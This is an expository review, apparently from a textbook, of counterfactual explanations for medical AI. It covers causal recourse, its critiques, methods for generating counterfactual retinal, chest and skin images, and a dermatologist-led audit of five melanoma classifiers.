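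A counterfactual that changes a blood test result is easier to mistake for treatment advice than one that gives the patient asthma. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that in pneumonia records from 1989, patients with a creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of failing kidneys, survived more often after adjustment for the other recorded risk factors. The paper warns that a purely data-driven protocol might withhold treatment to keep creatinine high, or even suggest raising it. Similarly, in newer intensive-care records, patients with a sodium level above 155 mEq/L, which is dangerously high, had a lower mortality risk than those at 145, the top of the healthy range, probably because doctors treat the severe cases more aggressively. A counterfactual search on a model trained on such records could therefore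 lower a patient's predicted risk by raising her sodium.

People readily mistake a statement about a model for one about causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, from education to owning an office plant. A second group also learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000. A third group saw the prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had owned an office plant. The third group was more willing to recommend the changes than either other group. Yet they didn't rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the second group did, so the counterfactuals seem to have changed their beliefs about causes specifically.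 In a second experiment, pointing out that AI systems capture correlations weakened the effect.

Clinicians may be more careful than lay people thinking about salaries, but the medical literature also encourages readers to mistake counterfactuals for causal advice. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, recommend counterfactuals for decisions such as treatment eligibility because they turn a model's behaviour into "actionable levers". That phrase is fair when a score decides who qualifies for a treatment, but the changes that would alter the score are a poor guide to what would change the disease.

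### Why Wachter's method leaves causes out

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change to some variables while the others stay constant, and they acknowledge that this treats the variables as independent. Their first defence is that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors. If a nurse typed a glucose of 150 instead of 105, the rest of the record is unaffected, so only glucose needs correcting. The L1 distance also suits this purpose because it corresponds to assuming that errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which most are small and a few are large.

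Their other defence is that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. An organisation would have to work out how the number of pregnancies, age and BMI affect one another, and then explain this to lay people, for whom it may be irrelevant. They concede that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model may eventually help medical professionals choose an intervention for a patient at risk.

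This is a reasonable defence of counterfactuals for checking data or contesting a decision. But Wachter and colleagues also want explanations to help people get a better result in future. In lending, the model's output determines whether an applicant gets the loan she wants, whereas in medicine it only estimates whether a patient will stay well.

### When losing weight also lowers glucose

With her glucose fixed at 150, the invented patient had to reach a BMI of 18 to lower her predicted risk to 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of BMI she loses also lowers her glucose by 2 mg/dL. Each unit then reduces the logit by 0.10 directly and by another 0.08 through glucose. To lower her logit by the required 1.7, she has to lose about 9.4 units (1.7 / 0.18), which gives her a BMI of 25.6 and a glucose of 131.1. If she had followed the original explanation down to a BMI of 18, her glucose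 would have fallen to 116 and her predicted risk to 0.20, far below the 0.5 threshold.

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating which variables cause which. This example needs only one:

glucose = 2 × BMI + U

U stands for everything else that affects her glucose, such as her genes and her diet. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, compute the effect of a change in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

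1. Infer the patient's unobserved factors. Her glucose is 150 and her BMI is 35, so U = 150 − 70 = 80.
2. Intervene. Set BMI to 25.56, whatever normally determines it.
3. Predict. Her glucose becomes 2 × 25.56 + 80 = 131.1, and the risk model takes both new values.

Inferring U makes the answer specific to her. Another woman with the same BMI but a glucose of 130 has a U of 60, and the same weight loss would lower her glucose to 111.1.

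The equation also has a direction. If a drug lowers the patient's glucose, her BMI stays at 35, because in this model glucose has no effect on BMI. A distance function based only on correlations, such as the Mahalanobis distance, does not capture this direction.

### From explanation to recourse

Karimi and colleagues use these steps for algorithmic recourse, which means finding actions that a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. They search for the smallest action instead of the closest changed record, and they count only what the person does, not the changes that follow from it. Measured in MADs, as before, lowering the patient's BMI by 9.4 is an action of size 1.9, while lowering her glucose to 107.5 is one of size 2.1. With the same risk model and scale, the calculation that treated the variables as independent recommended changing glucose, but including the causal link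 changes the recommendation to losing weight.

"Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proves that making the changes in a counterfactual generally produces the counterfactual record only if the changed variables affect no others. It also proves that the easiest action chosen with a causal model never takes more effort than one read directly from a counterfactual. For 50 people whom a credit model had rated as risky, the actions read from counterfactuals took on average 39 per cent more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on an assumed causal diagram with equations fitted to the data, and nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked.

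An action can also replace a variable's normal causes or add to them. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a patient with diabetes who receives extra insulin, which adds to the insulin already in the blood without stopping the body's own regulation. Amputation, by contrast, overrides the normal causes.

Even a correct causal calculation of this kind may recommend an action that does nothing for the disease. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a model that uses symptoms to predict whether hospital visitors have Covid. Cough drops change a visitor's symptoms and could flip the prediction, but the visitor remains infected. Cough drops would still qualify under Karimi's method, because its goal is to change the prediction.

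König and colleagues therefore include the disease in the causal model and look for the least burdensome action that is likely enough to bring real improvement. They can restrict the search to causes of the disease, which allows vaccination but rules out cough drops. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, their recommendations led to both improvement and a changed decision when the causal knowledge was correct.

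They also argue that a person contesting a decision needs an explanation that is true to the model, whereas advice on what to do must be true to the process that produced the data. On this view, an auditor of the pneumonia model should see the counterfactual about asthma, but no patient should act on it.

### Causal models of images

Individual pixels in a scan do not cause one another, so a deep causal model puts the image at the end of the causal diagram. For example, age and dementia both affect the size of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, and all three affect how a brain scan looks. A neural network replaces the equation that produces the image.

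The three steps stay the same. The network first infers the unobserved factors, such as the shape of the patient's skull, that together with the recorded variables reproduce her actual scan. The analyst then changes a variable, for example by removing the dementia, and the network generates the scan she would have had, with smaller ventricles but the same skull and age. An image generator that has learned only correlations might also make her look younger, because people without dementia tend to be younger. Running the diagnostic model on the new scan shows how the change affects its prediction. One teaching study used chest X-rays generated by a causal model.

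The method assumes that the diagram is right, that no unrecorded factor affects several of the variables, and that the network can recover the unobserved factors from the scan. The last assumption is especially uncertain for images. Two networks can reproduce the training scans equally well and still produce different predictions of how one patient's scan would have looked without the disease. Nobody can check these predictions against a real scan, because no patient can be scanned with and without the disease at the same moment. A realistic image is therefore weak evidence that the causal model is correct.

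### Several diseases, several treatments

Karimi and colleagues say their main limitation is that they rely on the true causal model, which people rarely know in practice. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises later work showing that guaranteeing recourse requires the full model. The causal diagram without the equations can still support recommendations that succeed with high probability.

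The causal diagram is hard to draw for a patient with several diseases. Suppose some patients in the data take steroid tablets for lung disease. Steroids can raise both weight and glucose, so the two would rise together even if weight had no effect on glucose. An analyst whose records omit the steroids would overestimate how much losing weight lowers glucose. If the true effect in the invented example were 1 mg/dL per unit of BMI instead of 2, the patient's glucose would be 140.6 mg/dL at a BMI of 25.6, and her predicted risk would be 0.59, still above the threshold.

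Treatments also change more than their target. Some diabetes drugs lower glucose but cause weight gain. If one brought the patient's glucose to 107.5 and raised her BMI by 2, her predicted risk would be 0.55, even though her glucose had reached the value in the explanation. Karimi and colleagues leave actions that change several variables at once to future work, along with causal loops. Such loops are common in patients with several diseases. For example, a failing heart harms the kidneys, which in turn strains the heart.

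The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Ten diseases and treatments, each present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways, and even a large hospital will have seen few patients with most of these combinations. Their outcomes also reflect things the records may omit, including, as Lengerich and colleagues note, how urgent the case seemed to the patient and the clinician. For a patient with a rare combination, a randomised trial of the treatment in similar people, if one exists, is much better evidence than an equation fitted to hospital records.

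### The critique by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan

Even knowing the causes would not settle which change to recommend. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that counterfactual explanations are useful only under assumptions that people seldom notice. Their examples come mostly from credit, but each has a medical counterpart.

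One assumption behind treating a counterfactual explanation as advice is that a change in a variable corresponds to an action. A loan applicant who is told to increase his income might take a better-paid job and then be refused because he hasn't held it long enough, a factor left out of the explanation. Similarly, a patient who reads an explanation about glucose alone won't learn from it that gaining weight could cancel the benefit.

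Another reason is that the relative size of two changes depends on the training data. A year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Two hospitals whose data have different median absolute deviations (MADs) could likewise give the same woman different advice.

Counterfactual explanations also depend on the assumption that a decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life. For example, a patient might lower her BMI by stopping an antidepressant that causes weight gain, but then become seriously depressed.

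Finally, counterfactual explanations assume that the model is stable, that it has only two outcomes and that its prediction moves in only one direction as a variable rises. The last assumption fails in the intensive-care data, where predicted mortality rises with creatinine up to about 3.5 mg/dL and then falls. A patient who moved only part of the way towards a counterfactual beyond the peak could therefore end up with a worse score.

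Causal recourse partly addresses this problem because it accounts for how changing one variable affects others, but it requires a causal model. Offering several counterfactuals lets patients apply what they know about their own lives. Barocas and colleagues object that enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, which companies want to protect. A hospital that built its own model has less reason to keep it secret.

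Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating the explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the lender has since retrained the model. König and colleagues reply that if the changes bring no real improvement, such a promise commits the lender to a wrong classification. Similarly, a clinic that promised to reclassify a patient as low-risk could not guarantee that she would stay healthy. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) instead trains the model to account for how people's responses to its recommendations will change the data.

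Barocas and colleagues also describe a paradox. To give advice that respects a person's priorities, a lender would have to collect intimate details of her life, which would reduce her autonomy. They contrast lenders with lawyers, who also learn private facts but must act in the client's interest. Doctors are in much the same position as lawyers, so the paradox is less troubling when a doctor discusses several counterfactuals with a patient than when software sends her one.

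## Generating counterfactual medical images

The search that finds a counterfactual for a patient's record can also be applied to a scan, changing pixels instead of glucose and BMI, but it usually returns an image that looks identical to the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a retinal photograph of about 607,000 pixels a logit of −3 for retinopathy, which is a probability of about 0.05. If making any one pixel a shade lighter or darker changes the logit by 0.00001, then changing every pixel by one shade, each in the direction that raises the logit, raises it by about 6. The probability becomes about 0.95, and no ophthalmologist could see the difference between the two images.

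An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues observe that one standard definition, the smallest change to an image that changes its class, also describes a counterfactual. The usual attacks use distance functions that favour small changes to many variables, which produce an invisible haze that looks nothing like a haemorrhage. Switching to the L1 distance would not help, because a few bright specks don't look like a haemorrhage either. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. In 2017 they thought that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could better describe what real images have in common.

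An adversarial example is faithful to the classifier, since the change flips the prediction, but a clinician can't learn anything from it. The remedies therefore restrict the search to images that could be real, or at least to changes that people can see. The classifier's prediction can't provide this restriction, so it usually comes from a second network, and part of the resulting image may have little to do with the classifier.

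### Moving through a compressed space

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. The list is the image's position in the latent space. A decoder trained only on chest X-rays tends to produce something like a chest X-ray even when the numbers change a little. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, use this to explain a chest X-ray classifier f:

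1. Encode the patient's X-ray x as z = E(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to z, working back through the decoder D.
3. Move along the gradient: z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z.
4. Decode the result: x′_λ = D(z_λ).

A positive λ raises the prediction and a negative one lowers it. Images generated over a range of λ can be played in order as a short video in which, for example, the heart shrinks as the prediction of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) falls. Cohen and colleagues typically let the prediction fall by 30 per cent and rise by 5 per cent, because they found that removing a disease from the image showed it more clearly than exaggerating it.

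A major strength of the method is its simplicity. The autoencoder and the classifier are trained separately, so one autoencoder can work with many existing classifiers. When classifiers share an autoencoder, any difference between the resulting images comes from the classifiers. For one enlarged heart, the image for one classifier changed mostly the right side of the heart, while the image for another changed both sides.

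The size of the latent space strongly affects the generated images. When it was large, the changes were spotty and did not clearly affect how the disease looked. When it was smaller, the heart visibly grew and shrank, but if it was too small, the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues chose a latent space of 4,608 numbers per image.

Compression also removes information the classifier uses. When Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays with a disease through the autoencoder without applying any shift, the predictions fell by 0.12 on average. One classifier's mean prediction for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Whatever caused that drop is missing from every image in the video, so the method can't show it. Users of Latent Shift should compare the shifted images with the rebuilt X-ray instead of the original, and report how much rebuilding alone changed the prediction.

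### Training a generator against the classifier

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, train a new image generator for the classifier they want to explain. The user supplies an image and an amount δ by which the classifier's output should change. During training, the generator pays a penalty for breaking any of these rules:

- The new image must look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. The pair is a generative adversarial network, or GAN.
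- The classifier's output for the new image must be f(x) + δ.
- A δ of zero must return the original image, and a change followed by its reverse must restore it.

Raising δ in steps produces a series of images in which the signs of disease gradually strengthen. Singla and colleagues tested this on cardiomegaly, using a dataset of 224,000 chest X-rays. To measure the heart in a generated image, they used a separate network to outline the heart in the original X-ray, then warped that outline to fit the new image. The heart grew as the target output rose, although the generator had not been given any information linking cardiomegaly to heart size.

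This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the discriminator compares each generated image with real images for which the classifier gave a similar output. Training therefore pushes the generator to add any feature that usually accompanies a high output, whether or not the classifier responds to it. If patients with large hearts also tend to have some other feature, the generated images may show both.

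Singla and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise smiles from photographs in which everyone who smiled was a man. Depending on the direction of the change, 12 or 35 per cent of its counterfactuals changed the person's apparent gender, compared with 7 or 8 per cent for a classifier trained on balanced data. So the method can reveal a shortcut, but some unwanted changes occur even with the balanced classifier.

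Generating counterfactuals proved harder for X-rays than for faces. Singla and colleagues found that a generated image was closer to its own original than to the images generated for other people 88 per cent of the time for smiles, but only 28 per cent of the time for X-rays. The generator kept the size and shape of the lungs but reproduced the breasts and collarbones poorly. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) note that such generators can also drop small objects such as pacemakers, so a clinician might think that the pacemaker had caused the original prediction. Their later version for chest X-rays adds penalties based on two further networks, one that outlines the anatomy and one that detects foreign objects.

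Each new classifier needs its own generator, and Cohen and colleagues warn that GANs are slow and difficult to train. A later paper, *DISSECT* (2021), also notes that Progressive Exaggeration finds only one way to flip a prediction. If a classifier responds to both heart size and fluid in the lungs, the images may show only one or mix the two.

### Steering a diffusion model

Many recent methods use a diffusion model. To train one, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo one step at a time. The trained network can then produce a new image from pure noise. To make a counterfactual, the program adds only half of the noise to the patient's image, which removes the fine detail but keeps the rough structure. The program then steers the network as it fills the detail back in.

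At each step the network proposes a slightly cleaner image, and the program shifts the proposal by

c × (direction that raises the target class) − λ × (direction away from the original).

The classifier's gradient gives the direction that raises the target class, and the gradient of the distance function gives the direction away from the original. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced this scheme for everyday photographs, scales both to the same length so that the weights c and λ have the same effect on every image. Most classifiers were not trained on noisy images, so the program first estimates the finished image and computes the classifier's gradient for that estimate.

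Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, applied the method to retinal photographs. They trained a diffusion model with 1,000 noise steps on about 49,500 photographs, and a classifier to separate eyes with moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy from the rest. The classifier was 92.4 per cent accurate.

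The ordinary classifier's gradients were too weak to guide the diffusion model in drawing disease. When the model altered a healthy retina to show retinopathy, the result looked much like the original, with hardly noticeable lesions. As with adversarial examples, an ordinary classifier's gradient often points towards changes that raise the output without drawing anything a person would recognise. Removing lesions was easier and worked even with the weak gradients.

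Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore trained a second, adversarially robust classifier. Its training repeatedly applies small adversarial changes to the images and penalises the network if its output changes. This discourages the network from relying on faint patterns, so its gradients point towards visible features such as haemorrhages. However, accuracy fell to 90.0 per cent, and balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased eyes equal weight, fell from 80.7 to 74.4 per cent. Pictures made with the robust classifier alone would explain a less accurate model than the one a clinic would want to use.

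The compromise is called cone projection. A gradient is a direction in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, so two gradients form an angle. The directions within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient form a cone. If the robust classifier's gradient lies inside the cone, the program uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the program turns it towards the ordinary gradient until it reaches the cone's edge.

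The original method fixed the angle at 30°. A step of length 1 along the edge of this cone moves 0.87 (the cosine of 30°) in the direction of the ordinary classifier's gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it, in a direction set entirely by the robust classifier. For small steps, the ordinary classifier's score for the target class therefore rises 87 per cent as fast as it could. At this angle, the generated lesions looked almost as good as those made with the robust classifier alone.

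### Testing the retinal images on specialists

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, some of them authors of the study, had up to 20 seconds to pick out the computer-generated image from each set of three photographs. They identified 36.3 per cent of the diffusion images (95 per cent confidence interval 31.7 to 41.1), against 33 per cent expected by chance. Images with disease added were harder to spot than those with disease removed, perhaps because the diffusion model smooths the retina as it removes lesions.

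The older method used for comparison, sparse counterfactuals, changes the image directly along a robust classifier's gradients, without a diffusion model. It tends to hide lesions under artificial-looking blood vessels and to draw waves around them. Ophthalmologists spotted these generated images about 90 per cent of the time and the AI researchers about 81 per cent, so the diffusion model made the images more realistic.

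In another test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed retinopathy that needed a referral. They were right for 81 per cent of the real photographs and 78 per cent of the generated ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the sample was small, and the confidence interval also includes the possibility that the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high for generated images. Ilanchezian and colleagues had used only generated images that more than five people had taken for real in the earlier test, so an unselected set would probably have done worse.

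With a classifier for all five grades, the program could produce convincing images of mild and moderate retinopathy, but for the severe and proliferative grades it usually added only a few scattered haemorrhages. The classifier's probability for the target grade then stayed below 0.25, so these images were not valid counterfactuals. Severe and proliferative cases were rare in the training data. The images also lacked the laser scars seen in some real photographs of advanced disease. This does not show that the classifier ignores laser scars, because the program never reached the target grade.

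Ilanchezian and colleagues also tried optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists beat chance at spotting generated images of every type, and they spotted 66.7 per cent of those meant to look healthy. The program filled the cavities left by disease with tissue of the right texture but did not restore the normal thickness of the layers. Drusen, which are deposits under the retina, appeared as unnaturally regular waves.

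### How far the image may move

Unlike in Wachter's formula, a higher weight λ on the distance penalty keeps the generated image closer to the patient's original retinal photograph. Ilanchezian and colleagues tested several values of λ on photographs that the classifier had graded correctly, 73 of them healthy and 100 diseased.

| λ | Healthy to diseased: prediction did not flip | Diseased to healthy: prediction did not flip | Appearance |
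|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.1% | 27.0% | Few, small new lesions; traces of more advanced disease remain |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 14.0% | Still few new lesions and some traces; vessels largely preserved |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.0% | More and sharper new lesions; remaining traces are fainter |
| 0.2 | – | – | Large new lesions; old ones mostly gone, but vessels altered |

Adding disease to an image takes less change than removing it, because a few small lesions are enough to make a healthy eye referable, while an eye with advanced disease may have lesions all over the retina. No single setting is therefore best for both directions. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5 over 0.3 and describe the choice as a matter of judgement.

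The setting also affects what a viewer concludes about the classifier. At 0.2, some blood vessels became straighter when the program removed the disease. The classifier may respond to vessel shape, which changes in advanced retinopathy, or the weak penalty may have let the diffusion model redraw the vessels. Generating the same patient's counterfactual at several settings can help distinguish these explanations, because a feature that changes even under a strong penalty is more likely to matter to the classifier, though this is not proof.

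### Why a realistic image may not be faithful

The retinal images look real because the diffusion model has learned what retinas look like, independently of the classifier. Even if ophthalmologists can't tell the images from photographs, that doesn't show which features the classifier uses. The grading test shows that the lesions look like retinopathy to doctors, but it doesn't show that they caused the classifier's prediction to change.

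Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the problem on everyday photographs. They used cone projection to explain a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The pictures should have shown no meaningful change, but five other classifiers assigned 14 to 23 per cent of them to the target class. Without the robust classifier's gradients, the figure dropped to 4 per cent or less, so the meaningful changes had come from the robust classifier.

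The random network never classified any of these pictures as the target class, so discarding every picture that fails to flip the prediction, as Väth and colleagues recommend, would have removed them all. But this does not help when a working classifier's prediction does flip. For ConvNeXt, an accurate network, 95 per cent of the pictures made with cone projection flipped the prediction to the target class, as did 83 per cent of those made without it. The other classifiers assigned 28 to 54 per cent of the pictures made with cone projection to the target class, but only 1 to 20 per cent of those made without it, so most of the pictures made from ConvNeXt's own gradients were adversarial examples.

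*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 everyday photographs, and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73 per cent of cases. The program was therefore almost always working at the edge of the cone, and the paper concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the target classifier alone. The percentage may differ for retinal photographs, but the mechanism is the same.

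In the retinal study, the ordinary gradient alone produced lesions that were hardly visible, so most of the visible disease in the final images probably comes from the robust classifier and the diffusion model. The larger part of each step still follows the ordinary gradient, which could flip the prediction through invisible changes while the visible lesions contribute little. A developer could check this by copying only the visible lesions into the original photograph and running the ordinary classifier on the result. If the prediction does not flip, the lesions are not a sufficient explanation.

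As another check, Cohen and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and measured how quickly each type of explanation changed. Heatmaps made from the Latent Shift images changed fastest among the methods they compared, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned. Guided backpropagation, an older method, produced very similar heatmaps even after much of the network had been randomised.

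An unrealistic image can also be faithful to the classifier. The OCT counterfactuals with the wrong layer thickness looked fake to ophthalmologists, but Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness. If so, an image that changes only the texture accurately reflects how the classifier works. Alternatively, the diffusion model may have been unable to redraw the layers, and we can't tell from the image alone which explanation is right.

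### Counterfactuals without a generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that the usual methods explain one black box with another. Their method uses no generator and searches for what would make a classifier label a healthy-looking scan as diseased.

It needs a reference set of images that the classifier labels as diseased. For each of these, a program called ReX covers different parts of the image with a blank value and records which combinations keep the label. By repeating this with smaller and smaller parts, it finds a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label on its own. A stricter version, the "complete explanation", also requires that the label disappears when these pixels are covered. The method then takes an image labelled healthy and proceeds as follows:

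1. Find the most similar image in the reference set and collect the pixel values in its explanation.
2. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, either where the explanation lay in the other image or where a clinician chooses.
3. Move each pixel inside the rectangle slightly towards the nearest of the collected values, and run the classifier again.
4. Continue until the label changes or the image has moved too far from the original. In the latter case, start again with a larger rectangle.
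5. Smooth the edges of the patch.

The method always gives the same result for the same image, unlike a diffusion model, whose random noise can change the result. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so a hospital could try it on closed software if it has enough images that the software labels as diseased. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier missed a real tumour in a brain scan, and the counterfactual shows how small a change would have made the classifier report one.

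Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They counted a counterfactual as successful only if it flipped the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. With complete explanations and fairly strict distance limits, 85 per cent succeeded on the brain scans and 67 per cent on the skin photographs. A diffusion method and GANterfactual, a GAN method, did worse at those limits because they changed the images much more. With looser limits, both did better than the new method on the skin photographs. GANterfactual's images were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests it had learned one standard change and applied it to every image.

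The comparison favours a method designed to make small changes, and Kelly and colleagues ran the two competitors with their default settings. Their method also relies on assumptions that don't come from the classifier, including the shape of the patch and the choice of the most similar image. It copies a tumour's pixel values but not its shape, so the result may not look like any tumour a radiologist has seen. Kelly and colleagues argue that this is acceptable in an audit, because a classifier is faulty if a medically meaningless change makes it report a tumour. They haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. For teaching a patient what retinopathy looks like, a diffusion model is the better choice.

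### Three-dimensional scans

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices that can contain many millions of values, which leaves even more room for invisible changes. *COGENT* (2026) represents a chest CT as a collection of soft three-dimensional blobs, known as Gaussians, and searches for a counterfactual by changing the numbers that describe the blobs rather than the individual values in the scan. When this was tested on Sybil, a classifier that predicts lung cancer risk, searching on the raw values produced chaotic changes, whereas searching on the blobs confined the changes to small regions that an expert could reasonably consider tumour-like. Physicians who evaluated the results also found that the changes highlighted clinically relevant features. This agreement makes the explanations easier to read, but it would not reveal whether Sybil also uses something that the blobs cannot represent.

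Some recent methods generate counterfactual brain MRI scans without a diagnostic classifier. *Imagining Alternatives* (2025) runs a diffusion model twice from the same random noise, with a different written description each time, such as a low or a high load of lesions. The two scans appear to show the same invented person. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) starts from a real scan. When age or sex is changed, a causal model calculates new volumes for the brain's regions, and a diffusion model then generates a scan to match. The researchers set each person's age to that at later visits and measured the fluid-filled ventricles in the generated scans. Ageing is one of the few changes that can be tested this way, because the same person can return years later for a real scan.

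Scans from these two methods become evidence about a diagnostic model only when someone runs that model on both versions.

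## Auditing a medical image model with counterfactuals

A single counterfactual image shows one way to change one prediction. To learn how a model treats photographs of melanoma in general, auditors need to produce many counterfactuals and count what changed in them. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this for five melanoma classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). Few developers had examined their models so systematically. DeGrave notes in his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), that groups who built networks to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays had reported only one to three saliency maps each.

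### Five classifiers and ten generators

The classifiers came from universities, app stores and a public competition.

| Classifier | Origin | Training images | Notable features of its counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic model | Dermoscopic and clinical | Irregular pigment networks; pinker images look more benign to it |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version won approval in Europe | Clinical | Darker lesions do not count towards melanoma on dermoscopic images |
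| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unknown | Irregular pigment networks; textured skin counts as benign; pinker images look more malignant |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | Unknown | Irregular pigment networks; white spots; prominent pores |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of a competition winner | Dermoscopic | Blue-white veil over the lesion; darker surrounding skin; cooler colours |

Dermoscopic images come from a device that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, while clinical images come from an ordinary camera. The audit used 20,260 dermoscopic images from the public ISIC archive and 889 clinical images from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. All the images showed either melanomas or harmless marks that resemble them. Each pairing of the five classifiers with the two datasets required its own generator, and each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train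 on one graphics card.

Training a generator against a classifier also requires the classifier's gradients, so the team needed the networks themselves. They extracted two from the apps' installation files. The developers of some other prominent models declined to share theirs, so the team could not audit those models. A hospital that can only submit images to a vendor's software would face the same obstacle.

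### Changing only what moves the output

DeGrave and colleagues modified the discriminator in Singla and colleagues' method, Progressive Exaggeration, because the original could reward the generator for adding features that the classifier ignores. For example, if photographs of melanoma often included a ruler, the original discriminator would reward the generator for drawing one in the malignant version, even if rulers had no effect on the classifier.

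The altered discriminator compares generated images with real images of every kind and does not receive the target score. Adding a ruler to the malignant version therefore helps the generator only if the ruler raises the classifier's output. The team also changed the generator's design so that it preserved fine details such as hair, which the original tended to lose.

They conclude that any attribute that differs between a benign and a malignant version matters to the classifier. That is a little too strong, because a generator can change two attributes together when they usually occur together in photographs. They acknowledge this for darker skin around a lesion, which could reflect either the patient's skin tone or the lighting. They also partly chose the size of the changes, by reducing the penalty for failing to restore the original image from a weight of 100 to 3, until the differences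 were large enough to see.

### Why the audit used opposing pairs

For every original photograph, the generator produced one version that the classifier should classify as benign and another that it should classify as malignant. For one lesion, Scanoma gave the two versions scores of 0.08 and 0.94, with a threshold of 0.5. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original.

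Comparing the two images in an opposing pair with each other, rather than with the original photograph, guards against changes that the generator makes to every image. If the generator always smooths the skin slightly, a comparison with the original would suggest that smooth skin affects the classifier's output. Both images in the pair have the same smoothing, so it does not appear as a difference between them.

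The protection fails if the generator makes an unwanted change in only one direction. The retinal diffusion model in the previous section may have done this, since it seemed to smooth the retina when removing lesions but not when adding them. The two images in an opposing pair would then differ in smoothness even if smoothness had no effect on the classifier's prediction.

### From pairs to counts

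The team kept a pair only if the classifier put its two versions on opposite sides of the threshold. Two dermatologists also rejected images with visible artefacts, such as marks resembling water droplets. To make the classifiers comparable, the team kept an original photograph only if its counterfactuals passed for all five. That left 92 clinical photographs, and the team chose to include a similar number of dermoscopic ones, 100. The 192 photographs and five classifiers gave 960 pairs.

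This screening improves the images but limits the conclusions they support. If a feature makes photographs hard for even one generator to reproduce, the screening removes those photographs for every classifier, and the feature may be rare or missing in the remaining set.

Both dermatologists then judged every pair independently. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to be malignant, and the order was random. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they could see. At first they described the differences in their own words. After each had finished 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a list to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task took each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

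The score for an attribute is the share of all judgements in which a dermatologist recorded a difference in a given direction. If one dermatologist reports a darker lesion in the malignant version of 60 pairs out of 100, and the other reports it in 40, the score is (60 + 40) / 200, or 0.5. The team called a direction predominant only if it was recorded more than twice as often as the opposite one.

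### What the five classifiers responded to

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier on both kinds of image, and the dermatologists recorded it in most pairs. The darker lesion was usually in the malignant version, which fits how dermatologists judge moles. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which its developers had never trained it on. Counterfactuals for all five classifiers also varied the number of colours in the lesion, and more colours usually meant a more malignant prediction.

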